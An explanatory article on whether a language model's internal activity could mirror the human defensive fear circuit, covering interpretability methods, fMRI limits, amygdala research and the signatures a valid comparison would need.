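# Testing whether an AI system's internal activity resembles a specific human brain circuit, such as the fear or fight-or-flight pathway

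## The claim that a network mirrors a brain circuit, and what it assumes

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another, a design loosely based on the brain. Over the past decade, neuroscientists have compared the activity inside these networks with brain recordings from people who saw the same pictures or heard the same words. They can often predict part of the brain's activity from the network's. Some people draw a narrower conclusion from such results, which is that a network contains a counterpart of one particular brain circuit (a set of connected brain areas that do a job together).

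One such claim is that a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, "has something like a fight-or-flight response inside it". In people, this response prepares the body for danger by speeding up the heart and tensing the muscles. It is produced by the defensive circuit, a set of connected brain areas that detect threat and trigger freezing, flight, fight and bodily arousal. The claim has some basis. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent "afraid" and other emotion concepts and affect what the model writes. They add that the mechanisms may be quite different from human emotional circuitry.

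Someone who makes the fight-or-flight claim could mean any of four things, from the least ambitious to the most:

1. The network carries the same information as the circuit. Given the network's activity, a researcher could work out what the circuit is doing.
2. The network arranges stimuli in the same way. If the circuit responds almost alike to a snake and a spider, and very differently to a teacup, so does the network.
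3. The matching activity does the same job. Threats raise it, and it pushes behaviour towards defence.
4. The parts and their connections work in the same way. The network has components that correspond to the areas of the circuit, and they pass corresponding signals along corresponding routes.

### What researchers measure in a network

A unit is one element of a network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Units are arranged in layers, and the input passes through the layers in order. Most well-known language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream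 is the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. In a large model it can hold tens of thousands of numbers per token, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

A single unit usually doesn't stand for one concept, such as fear or surprise. Units tend to respond to several unrelated things, as do many biological neurons (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). So researchers look for a direction (or vector), a weighted combination of many units that stands for one concept. One way to find an "afraid" direction is to average the activations over stories about frightened characters and subtract the average over stories about other emotions.

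A toy example shows how people use a direction. Suppose a layer had only three units, with activations (2, 0, 1) for the sentence "There is someone at the window", and suppose the "afraid" direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8). A probe is a simple classifier or projection that reads a concept out of activations. In this example, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results: 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to see how the network's behaviour changes. Adding the "afraid" direction three times gives (3.8, 0, 3.4) and raises the probe's reading from 2 to 5. Ablation means removing or silencing part of a network to see what it can no longer do. To ablate the "afraid" direction in this example, we subtract it twice, which leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6) and reduces the reading to zero.

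A probe detects a correlation, so it can find information about fear in the activations even if no later part of the network uses it. Steering and ablation change the activations, so they can show whether the network's behaviour depends on them.

### What a scanner measures in a brain

The brain side of the comparison consists of neurons, nerve cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Researchers can seldom record single neurons in people, so they mostly rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* that the blood response peaks about 4 to 6 seconds after the neurons become active and returns to baseline at about 12 to 20 seconds.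 A person listening to a story hears perhaps another dozen words before the response to one word peaks.

The smallest volume that an fMRI scan resolves is a voxel, typically 2 to 3 millimetres on a side according to IEEE's *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues mapped a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024) and found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. Support cells outnumbered neurons two to one. At that density, a voxel holds between 150,000 and 500,000 neurons, and the scanner returns one number for all of them. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because other parts of the brain have other densities. Researchers usually group voxels into a region of interest, a brain area that they mark out in advance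 for analysis. For fear, they usually choose the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe.

Even the direction of a change in the fMRI signal can mislead. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025), Epp, Castrillón and colleagues scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic and memory tasks and measured oxygen consumption alongside the fMRI signal. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. Their measurements cover the cortex, so they don't show how far the problem extends to the amygdala. Still, a network that perfectly predicts an fMRI signal has predicted changes in blood oxygenation, and a claim that it also matches neural activity needs separate evidence.

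### From the same information to the same mechanism

People often move from one reading of the claim to a stronger one without noticing. In *Mind over metrics*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Alex Williams warns against one such move, from shared information to shared arrangement. To test for shared information, researchers fit a regression that predicts brain recordings from a network's activations. A good fit doesn't show that the brain recordings would also predict the network. A network might contain everything needed to reconstruct the amygdala's activity, plus a great deal that the amygdala lacks, and the amygdala would then predict the network poorly. Shared arrangement applies equally in both directions. Researchers test it with geometric measures such as representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by whether they represent the same pairs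 of stimuli as alike or different.

Two networks can score as highly similar in geometry and still be organised quite differently inside. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) showed this with small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers trained 20 networks in the normal way and 20 with an extra term in the training objective that pushed groups of units to specialise, each in one digit. Both sets reached about 98.5% accuracy. Their RSA scores were nearly the same when each set was compared with normal networks, at 0.958 for the normal networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones. On a measure that compares how the units are organised, based on what each unit responds to, similarity fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also routed their computations through more digit-specific pathways and did somewhat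 worse on heavily blurred images. The result establishes that a large model and a brain could differ in this way and still get a near-perfect score, but it doesn't show how often they do, and recognising digits is very different from fear.

The philosopher Grujičić (2024) makes a related objection about vision in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. Versions of RSA that use different measures of similarity pick out different mechanisms as the ones that correspond. RSA itself does not determine which of these mechanisms matters for recognising objects.

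Doing the same job is another kind of property, because it concerns causes and effects. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust compares it to computer memory. A laptop has memory in the sense that it stores and retrieves information, and nobody takes this to mean that it experiences remembering. In the same functional sense, a model could have an emotion if some internal state did for the model what the emotion does for people. Rust still cautions against equating the two.

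Much of what the human fight-or-flight circuit does is prepare the body to act, for example by speeding up the heart, and a language model has no body. Anyone who claims that a network does the same job therefore has to describe the job loosely, perhaps as "detects danger and shifts behaviour accordingly", which also describes a smoke alarm. A useful version of the claim has to specify which features of the human response the network shares, in enough detail to exclude a smoke alarm.

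Two systems can also do the same job by different means. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 plus 5 makes 3. A person might add the numbers and carry. A small transformer learned to do it with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. The standard for the strongest reading is therefore high. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) starts from the account that a mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, their organisation and their activities, and how these produce the behaviour of interest. A fight-or-flight mechanism in a network would need all of these, matched to the human mechanism at some agreed level of detail.

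### Five premises

Suppose a study reports that a language model's activations predict amygdala activity in people listening to a frightening story. To conclude from this that the model contains something like a fight-or-flight response, one has to accept five premises.

1. *There is a defined human circuit with measurable signatures.* If there isn't, the claim has no target, and almost any resemblance could count in its favour. "The fear circuit" might mean the areas that produce freezing and a racing heart, or the areas behind subjective fear, the conscious feeling of being afraid. These need not be the same areas.
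2. *Network activity and brain recordings can be put into correspondence.* A study has to pair something in the network with something in the brain, such as the residual stream at layer 40 with the voxels of the amygdala a few seconds later. If no pairing makes sense, the score is a number about nothing in particular.
3. *The measured match has no other cause.* Frightening passages may also be louder, or contain shorter sentences. If the network and the amygdala both follow loudness or sentence length, the match is real and has nothing to do with threat.
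4. *The match is to this circuit rather than to others.* A network that predicts the amygdala may predict the visual and auditory areas just as well, or better. Then it resembles a brain that is following a story, and the word "fear" adds nothing.
5. *The matched activity plays the same causal role.* An activity pattern can track danger the way a speedometer tracks speed, without driving anything. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) cites several works on this gap between neural activity and its effect on behaviour, which purely correlational comparisons leave out.

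How many of these premises someone needs depends on what they are claiming. Someone who claims only that the network carries the same information as the circuit, or arranges stimuli in the same way, does not need the fifth premise. Anyone who claims that the network's activity does the same job as the circuit's does need it. For a claim about mechanism, the fifth premise must hold for each part of the circuit and for the connections between the parts.

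Each premise can also fail on its own. The first concerns human neuroscience, so it could turn out to be false without teaching us anything new about AI. Careful steering experiments could show that a model's "afraid" direction changes its behaviour, but this would not be evidence for or against the first four premises. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, and the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

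### Models as organisms

A high score doesn't show which features of a network's activations predict the brain activity. Mariya Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, attributes this to how much modern models represent at once. The activations for a single word can reflect its spelling, grammar, meaning and tone, and a regression can use whichever of these happens to vary with activity in the brain area. In Toneva's own research, models that had only processed text could predict activity in the auditory cortex because they represented word length.

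Toneva proposes treating pretrained models, which developers have already trained on a broad task such as predicting the next word, as "model organisms" rather than finished models of the brain. To make a traditional computational model, researchers build in the mechanism they think matters and check whether it reproduces the data. Language models were not built to test a theory of the amygdala, and their internal mechanisms mostly emerged in training. In this respect they are more like mice or fruit flies, which are complicated things that scientists did not design and have to investigate. Toneva wants researchers to first find out what computations a model performs, then perturb them to see which ones account for its resemblance to the brain.

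When a model fits the brain too poorly to be useful, Toneva suggests training it further on brain recordings of people listening to audiobooks or watching films, which she calls brain-tuning. She reports that brain-tuned models predict activity in new people and for new stories, and that word length doesn't fully explain the gains. Brain-tuning may well produce better models for research. But if the tuning data included frightened people, it would weaken a claim that the model mirrors the fight-or-flight circuit, because some of the resemblance would be a deliberate result of the training.

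The case for such model organisms is also stronger for language than for fear. In the abstract of an April 2026 talk, *Improving Large Language Models as Model Organisms of Language in the Human Brain*, Toneva points out that language has no clear counterpart in other animals, so researchers lack a living system in which to test mechanisms. By contrast, neuroscientists have studied threat responses in rats and mice for decades.

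Opinions differ on how much a model whose mechanisms are understood can reveal about brains. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about biological ones. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) accepts that larger models may keep getting better at predicting the brain without converging on its mechanisms, but still values the models' mechanisms as a source of hypotheses to test. For example, if a model represented how soon a threat will arrive separately from how bad it will be, researchers could look for the same separation in the amygdala.

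## The human fear and fight-or-flight circuit as a target for comparison

Neuroscientists worked out most of the defensive circuit in rats and mice, because they can switch chosen neurons on or off in these animals and watch what they do. Claims about language models usually refer to the human circuit. So the first of the five premises, that there is a defined human circuit with measurable signatures, depends on how much of the rodent wiring humans share. It also depends on what "fear" means, which neuroscientists still dispute.

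### From the threat to the body

Suppose a hiker sees a snake on the path. Signals from the eyes travel to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, then to the visual cortex at the back of the head, and reach the amygdala after several more stages of processing in the cortex. *An Honest Reckoning With the Amygdala and Mental Illness* (Fox and Shackman, 2024) describes the amygdala as a collection of at least 12 nuclei (clusters of neurons), each containing millions of cells. Much of the sensory information arrives at the lateral and basal nuclei, which researchers often group as the basolateral amygdala.

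Learning about threats also takes place in the lateral amygdala. If a rat hears a tone and then gets a shock, the connections that carry the tone to this area become stronger, and afterwards the tone alone excites neurons that did not respond to it before. The signal continues to the central nucleus, whose mostly inhibitory neurons send fibres to deeper parts of the brain. The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis lies just outside the amygdala as anatomists usually draw it, but it has similar connections and many of the same functions. Fox and Shackman point out that the central nucleus has more in common with the bed nucleus than with the lateral nucleus. They conclude that "the amygdala" is "neither a natural kind nor a singular unit". A study that treats it as one region of interest averages over parts that have different functions.

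The central nucleus and the bed nucleus act on the hypothalamus, which controls hormones and internal organs, and on the periaqueductal gray (PAG), a sleeve of cells around a fluid-filled canal in the midbrain. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, describes the PAG as a bottleneck that receives signals about many kinds of threat and sends commands to many parts of the body. In rodents, the lateral PAG produces active defence with a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure. The ventrolateral PAG produces freezing and hiding with a slower heartbeat and lower blood pressure, so a frightened animal does not always have a racing heart.

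In the last stage, the hypothalamus and the PAG activate cell groups in the brainstem and spinal cord. Motor neurons tense the muscles. Sympathetic nerves speed up the heart, widen the airways and make the adrenal glands release adrenaline within seconds. The hypothalamus also starts a slower chain of hormones that leads the adrenal glands to release cortisol over the following minutes.

Some routes skip parts of this sequence. The superior colliculus, another midbrain structure, gets signals straight from the retina and responds within 40 to 60 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 300 for the primate amygdala. In mice, activity in the superior colliculus builds up as a dark shape looms overhead. Cells in the PAG respond once that activity passes a threshold, and the mouse freezes or runs depending on how close shelter is. The prefrontal cortex also sends fibres directly to the PAG. In *Prefrontal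 long-range somatostatin inhibitory projections modulate fear expression*, researchers silenced one set of these fibres in mice while playing a tone the animals had learned to fear, and the mice froze less.

Most of the connections between these deep structures also run in both directions, so Adolphs proposes treating them as a single system whose stages differ more in time than in place. This complicates the strongest version of the claim, that a network's parts and connections match the circuit's, because a network that matched the textbook diagram box by box would match only a simplification of the circuit.

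### Freezing, fleeing and staying afraid

Recent work in mice has changed the diagram in two places, one of which concerns the choice between freezing and fleeing. Jonathan Fadok's group at Tulane University trained mice with a tone, then a burst of white noise, then a shock to the feet. The mice learned to freeze during the tone and to jump or dart during the noise. According to Neuroscience News' *How the Amygdala Decides Between Freezing and Fleeing*, the group then used optogenetics, which controls genetically selected neurons with light, on two cell types in the central nucleus. Silencing the CRF neurons reduced jumping, and exciting the SOM neurons replaced flight with freezing.

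The article's term for the two cell types, a "neural switch", is too simple, because exciting the SOM neurons and silencing them both reduced darting. The experiment does show that different cells within one nucleus promote opposite behaviours. fMRI can't separate the two cell types, because a single voxel contains both.

The other change concerns how long fear lasts. Neurons in the amygdala often respond to a threatening sound for less than a second, but the animal may stay frozen for as long as the sound continues. Mills, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Amygdalostriatal transition zone neurons encode sustained cue responses to guide defensive behaviors*, looked for a longer-lasting signal in a small area between the amygdala and the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. They taught mice that one 20-second tone predicted a shock and another predicted a reward. Many neurons in this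 area stayed active for all 20 seconds of the shock tone. After the researchers accounted for the animals' movements, 56% of the neurons still responded differently to the two tones, compared with 10% in control mice for which tones and shocks were unrelated.

Stimulating the transition zone made mice freeze. When the researchers silenced one of its cell types, defensive behaviour during the shock tone fell by nearly half, although the mice still froze as usual in a box where they had received shocks. Mills and colleagues note that the area lies directly above the amygdala, in the path of researchers' needles and optical fibres. Some older experiments on "the amygdala" may therefore have affected it too.

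All of this evidence comes from mice, and nobody yet knows how much the human counterpart of this area contributes. Still, these findings affect what would count as a match. Suppose a probe for "afraid" in a language model reads high throughout a frightening scene. Going by the mouse data, this pattern looks more like activity in the transition zone than in the amygdala. A researcher who had recorded only from the amygdala might wrongly report that the model fails to match the circuit.

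### How much of the circuit people share

The most disputed link in the human fear circuit is the "low road", a direct route from the thalamus to the amygdala that bypasses the cortex. *Mapping the subcortical pathways associated with fear in the human brain* (Kosteletou-Kassotaki, Mengxing and colleagues, 2026) searched for it in 113 people. The study used tractography, which reconstructs bundles of nerve fibres from the way water diffuses along them, and checked whether each route reappeared in a second session. The strongest and most reliable routes to the basolateral amygdala began in the medial geniculate nucleus, which relays sound, and in two parts of the pulvinar, which is involved in vision. A route from the mediodorsal nucleus was also prominent. Routes from the intralaminar nuclei varied more between sessions.

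Tractography can't show which way signals travel along a bundle, or whether they have any effect when they arrive. Other studies have looked for links with behaviour and brain activity. In *An afferent white matter pathway from the pulvinar to the amygdala*, people with denser fibres between the two structures recognised fearful faces better. Kragel (2021) found a functional pathway from the superior colliculus through the pulvinar to the amygdala, in which activity rose with the intensity of people's responses to unpleasant pictures and sounds, but not to pleasant pictures or pain. The auditory results are less consistent. In *An auditory “low road” for threat processing in humans*, denser fibres on the right side were associated with a stronger amygdala response to threatening voices whose loudness fluctuated quickly, but the researchers found no such link on the left.

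Adolphs says that the fast route contributes only a tiny amount to the amygdala's activity, and that the amygdala's visual input comes mainly from late stages of the cortex. Both sides could be right, since the route could exist and vary between people in ways that relate to behaviour, yet supply little of the amygdala's input. For now, it is safer to attribute fast, crude threat detection to the superior colliculus than to the amygdala.

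The evidence that the human amygdala takes part in fear is much better, and the best of it comes from damage and stimulation. A patient known as SM has lost nearly all of the amygdala on both sides. Fox and Shackman report that she shows a profound lack of fear of snakes, spiders, horror films, a haunted house and a real assault. She also doesn't learn to fear a signal that predicts something unpleasant. Stimulation has the opposite effect. One man compared 6 volts in the right amygdala to having a dog about to attack him, and at 8 volts he asked the researchers to stop. The fear grew with the voltage, came back in later sessions and was absent when the researchers only pretended to stimulate.

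People can feel fear without a working amygdala. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, 2013), three patients with amygdala damage on both sides inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, and all three had panic attacks. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). They described the sensation as entirely new. The result surprised the researchers, because one of them, John Wemmie, had earlier shown that the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide and produces fear. Feinstein concludes that the amygdala matters for external threats, but that the brain can produce panic about an internal threat without it. The study had only three patients, but one would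 be enough to refute the idea that all fear passes through the amygdala.

Brain scans of healthy people give a weaker signal than these cases might suggest. In the standard experiment, participants see a harmless stimulus that predicts a mild shock and another that doesn't, and researchers compare the amygdala's response to the two. Fox and Shackman note that the first fMRI results of this kind rested on 19 participants in total and that many groups failed to repeat them. *Temporally and anatomically specific contributions of the human amygdala* (Wen, Raio and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from 601 people who had all done the same version of the task. Participants saw two coloured lights eight times each, one after the other, and each light was followed by a shock five times. A light of a third colour appeared 16 times and was never followed by a shock.

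Averaged over the whole session, the amygdala responded only slightly more to the shock lights than to the safe light, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The difference was 0.51 in the first four presentations of the first shock light. The response then faded quickly, and late in the session the basolateral amygdala responded more to the safe light. A study using only the early trials would need about 80 people to detect the effect three times out of four. With all trials included, even 500 people weren't enough to detect it reliably.

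These numbers are a problem for anyone who plans to compare a language model with the amygdala. Studies that compare networks with brains often scan a few people for many hours. This improves the data for brain areas that respond the same way each time, but the amygdala doesn't. Its response may have faded or even reversed by the twentieth frightening passage, whereas a network that starts afresh with each passage produces the same activations for a given passage whatever came before it. A low similarity score could then mean that the participants got used to the material.

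### What the word "fear" refers to

Joseph LeDoux, whose experiments on rats helped make the amygdala famous, used to call the circuit a "fear system". The review *Understanding Emotions* recounts that he now considers this a mistake, because people take "fear" to mean the conscious feeling. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) argues that humans inherited from other animals a defensive survival circuit that detects danger and triggers behaviour and bodily changes. On this view, cognitive circuits in the cortex produce fear itself. A person's amygdala and PAG could then be highly active without the person feeling afraid, and the person could feel afraid when neither region is very active.

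Others think one circuit produces both the defensive response and the feeling of fear. Jaak Panksepp, who studied the amygdala and the PAG in rats, proposed that an inherited "emotion operating system" generates the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling, as *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* explains. Michael Fanselow, who also works on rats, has defended a version of this view against LeDoux. If they are right, a match with the defensive circuit would also be a match with the circuit that produces the feeling, and the claim about AI would be much more significant.

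Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the search for a fear circuit. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain assembles each instance of fear from general-purpose processes, using concepts that a person has learned, and no set of neurons is reserved for fear. Imaging gives this view some support. Adolphs describes a large study in which researchers predicted people's emotions from patterns of brain activity as they watched emotional films. This worked for fear, anxiety and disgust, but not for guilt or nostalgia. The informative activity was spread over many regions, mostly in the cortex. Other researchers have decoded fear from activity in the visual cortex alone.

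Adolphs replies to Barrett that the three camps are partly talking about different things. He separates emotion states, which drive behaviour, from emotion experiences and emotion concepts, and he thinks constructed emotion theory is a theory of concepts. People in a scanner who rate how they feel have to think about what "afraid" means, so the scan picks up the concept along with the experience. His best evidence for the separation is SM, who can describe what frightens people and how frightened people behave, although she lacks the state and seemingly the experience. Adolphs writes that "in this respect, she had just what a large language model would also have."

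SM lost both the defensive responses and the feeling of fear, as Panksepp and Fanselow would expect. LeDoux can answer that her cortex had nothing to interpret once the amygdala's signals stopped, and that the man whose stimulated amygdala terrified him felt terror because his cortex interpreted those signals. The carbon dioxide study shows that the feeling doesn't need the amygdala, but the patients' hearts raced too, so some other part of the defensive circuit may have produced both. None of these cases cleanly separates the feeling from the bodily response. They are harder for Barrett to explain, at least if her theory covers states as well as concepts, because damage to a small structure removed the response to outside threats but left the concept of fear intact.

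On this evidence, the first premise holds for the defensive circuit. Its main parts are known, animal experiments show what many of them do, and studies of brain damage and stimulation confirm that the amygdala plays a role in people. The finer steps inside the human amygdala are less certain because scanners can barely resolve them. The premise fails for a circuit that produces subjective fear, since researchers don't agree on where that circuit would be or whether it exists. A study that compares a language model with the brains of people reading about danger may well detect the concept of fear in the cortex rather than either circuit.

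### Signatures of the defensive circuit

To compare the circuit with something as different as a language model, researchers need properties that don't depend on neurons. David Anderson and Adolphs proposed such criteria for studying emotion in any animal, including flies. The review *Animal emotion* reports that they define an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system that leads to bodily, behavioural and cognitive responses, and in some animals to subjective ones. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* lists four basic features of such a state: it is positive or negative (valence), it tends to outlast its trigger (persistence), it can be weak or strong (intensity), and different situations can set it off (generalisation).

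Adolphs uses features such as generalisation and intensity to tell emotions from reflexes. The knee-jerk reflex has only one trigger, a tap below the kneecap. A tiger, a bear or a person with a gun can all cause fear, and fear can make someone hide, run or fight. It can also grow from anxiety to panic. A smoke alarm has one kind of trigger and one volume, so its response doesn't generalise or vary in intensity. Valence is less useful for this distinction because reflexes have it too.

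Persistence has at least two biological causes. Neurons that excite one another in loops can keep a signal going after the input has stopped, and slow-acting chemical messengers can hold a group of cells in an altered state. Caltech reports that Anderson's group found that lasting fear in mice involves continuing electrical activity in the hypothalamus as well as stress hormones, which researchers had long considered its cause.

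Experiments on the defensive circuit suggest further signatures, including fast, coarse detection and learning. The circuit also learns to stop responding. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes an experiment in which mice froze and then fled to a shelter when a shadow first loomed over them. By the third day they hardly reacted. Much of their interpeduncular nucleus, a midbrain area that had signalled to fear-related regions on the first day, had also gone quiet.

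The kind of response also changes as danger gets closer, unlike in scaling, where the same response gets stronger. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, describe a sequence in which people imagine possible encounters and make places safe before any threat appears. When a possible threat turns up, they first orient towards it and then assess it, predicting what it will do and looking for safety. Adolphs gives the example of a mouse, which may freeze when a threat is distant but flees into its burrow when the threat is imminent.

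### Which signatures a text model could have

A model that only reads and writes text could show something like six of the seven signatures in the table. The tests in the middle column are possible designs.

| Signature | Possible test in a text model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, coarse detection | Early layers respond to "snake" even in "snake plant", and later layers correct the error | Layers have an order but no fixed duration in milliseconds |
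| Scaling with threat | The "afraid" reading rises as a bear in a story comes from 500 metres to 5 | The numbers alone could change the reading |
| Persistence | The reading stays high in neutral text after the threat has gone | The model can look back at the frightening words |
| Generalisation | One direction responds to a bear, a gun and a gas leak | The passages may share words such as "danger" |
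| Learning and extinction | The reading for "blue light" rises after a story pairs it with shocks, and falls once the shocks stop | The learning happens within one text and leaves the network's connections unchanged |
| Change of response as danger nears | In a text game, the model's choices switch from watching to hiding to escaping | The model may be reproducing a pattern from adventure stories |
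| Bodily output | None | There is no heart, gland or muscle to act on |

Persistence is the hardest of the six to interpret. A mouse's hypothalamus stays active after the threat has gone, whereas a transformer can infer again at every word, from the earlier text, that something frightening happened. A probe can give the same reading in both cases. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion representations in Claude mostly follow the current passage, so persistence needs a separate test. One test would be to delete the frightening sentences, keep the neutral ones that followed and run the text again. If the reading drops to normal, the model was depending on the deleted sentences.

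A text model's lack of a body matters less on some theories than on others. Adolphs points out that a person can be afraid while completely paralysed, so he doesn't count the motor neurons as part of the emotional state. By that reasoning, a text model could in principle have the central part of a defensive state without the motor output. It still couldn't have a fight-or-flight response in the ordinary sense, and a sentence such as "my heart is pounding" is no substitute for one, because SM could have written it. A text model also has no counterpart to the internal alarm that carbon dioxide set off in Feinstein's patients.

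SM's case also shows how weak some of the other tests are. Someone who understands fear but doesn't feel it could still say that a bear at 5 metres is scarier than one at 500, that guns and gas leaks are both frightening, and that people run when a threat gets close. A model trained on human writing could pass these tests by having a good concept of fear, without anything resembling the defensive circuit. Tests are more informative when they use situations where the circuit's activity differs from a sensible judgement of the danger.

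Habituation is one such place. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the amygdala's response to the lights faded within a few presentations, even though shocks still followed the lights and participants presumably still expected them. If a model's "afraid" reading simply tracks how dangerous the light is in the story, it should rise and stay high. A reading that rose and then faded on a similar schedule would be harder to explain by knowledge about fear alone. The model's response could also shrink simply because repeated text becomes easier to predict, so the story would need a harmless light that appears equally often for comparison.

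## What an artificial unit can be compared with in a brain

The second premise is that researchers can sensibly pair something in a network with something in a brain. A network's units differ from biological neurons in ways that matter more for some claims than for others, though the pairing can look obvious because engineers often call units "neurons".

### Units and neurons

At any moment a neuron either fires a spike or stays silent, so the nearest biological equivalent of a unit's activation is a firing rate averaged over many repetitions. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) compares this rate to the unit's value after its nonlinearity, a fixed curve that typically maps negative values to zero or near zero. It compares the value before the nonlinearity to the averaged electrical effect of the signals arriving at a neuron.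 Both comparisons leave out the timing of individual spikes.

Researchers often take a language model's activations from the residual stream, but a single entry in that stream resembles a neuron less than a unit inside one of the layers does. No nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, and entries can be negative, unlike firing rates.

Even so, real neurons may behave more like simple units than their biology suggests. Lynn (2026), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, modelled each neuron as a logistic unit, which multiplies the activity of other neurons by weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of firing. In a recording of 1,485 cells from the mouse hippocampus, a memory area, the activity of only 214 other cells explained over 90% of a typical neuron's variability. The model explained 91% in the mouse visual cortex and 62% in a roundworm.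 The recordings didn't resolve individual spikes, and the weights may partly reflect shared influences on the cells rather than connections between them.

Research on dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, suggests that neurons are more complicated. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 study in which Poirazi and Mel needed an artificial network of at least two layers to predict the output of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. The paper counts this as evidence that one neuron can do the work of a small network. Human neurons may be even harder to predict, since in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, deep networks imitated detailed simulations of human pyramidal neurons less accurately than simulations of rat ones. Lynn's results are compatible with these findings, because a cell may be capable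 of calculations it seldom performs. None of these studies covers the human amygdala, so the comparison between a unit and an amygdala neuron rests on evidence from other brain areas and mostly from other animals.

### Units and voxels

Most studies of people can't pair units with neurons, because they record voxels rather than single neurons. García-Amado and Prensa (2012), in *Stereological Analysis of Neuron, Glial and Endothelial Cell Numbers*, examined the amygdalas of seven people after death and estimated an average of 15.3 million neurons in 956 cubic millimetres. At that density, about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a voxel 2 millimetres wide contains about 128,000 neurons. The whole amygdala fills about 120 voxels of that size. It fills about 35 voxels that are 3 millimetres wide, an average of fewer than three for each of the 13 nuclear subdivisions that García-Amado and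 Prensa distinguish.

Some neurons affect blood flow far more than others, so a voxel's fMRI signal isn't a simple average of its neurons' activity. According to *The complex contribution of NOS interneurons in the physiology of cerebrovascular regulation*, one class of cells makes up 0.3% of the neurons in the cortex but accounts for about half of the blood vessels' response to neural stimulation. *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain* points out that fMRI also can't separate excitatory from inhibitory neurons, and that it detects a preference for a stimulus only if many neurons in one place share it. If threat-sensitive cells in the amygdala are scattered among cells with other preferences, a voxel may show little response to threat.

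A voxel's signal may not even follow spikes. *Stimulus-induced dissociation of neuronal firing rates and local field potential gamma power* cites several studies in which the fMRI signal followed the electrical effects of incoming signals more closely than it followed spikes. If these studies are right, a unit's value before the nonlinearity could be better to compare with a voxel's signal than its value afterwards. Thobani and colleagues tried accounting for the nonlinearity when they predicted one person's fMRI responses from another's. It didn't help, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the difference.

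A voxel pools many cells, so its natural counterpart in a network is a weighted combination of many units. Such a combination may also be the natural counterpart of much finer recordings. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* compared recordings from inside people's brains with a vision network's activations. In the left fusiform gyrus, an area involved in recognising objects and faces, about 41% of the visually responsive recording channels followed a direction in the network's activations, meaning a weighted combination of its units. One channel, for instance, followed the change from natural to artificial objects.

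### Concepts that share units

A network can represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the basic reason units then respond to several things: there are too few units for each concept to have its own.

A layer with two units could represent three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart, with fear at (1, 0), hunger at (−0.5, 0.87) and music at (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit then changes with all three concepts, so it can't be called the fear unit. A probe along the fear arrow still works well when only one concept is present, reading 1 for fear and −0.5 for hunger or music. If all three occur together, the arrows cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme therefore depends on only a few concepts being present at a time.

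This complicates comparisons, because two systems can pack the same concepts into their units in different ways. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect on common similarity scores in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. If two systems encode the same concepts in unrelated random ways, and there are far more concepts than units, the expected RSA score is roughly the number of units divided by the number of concepts. With 1,000 units and 10,000 concepts, it would be about 0.09, even though the two systems represent the same concepts. In their simulations, some pairs of systems that shared only some of their concepts scored higher than more heavily compressed pairs with identical concepts.

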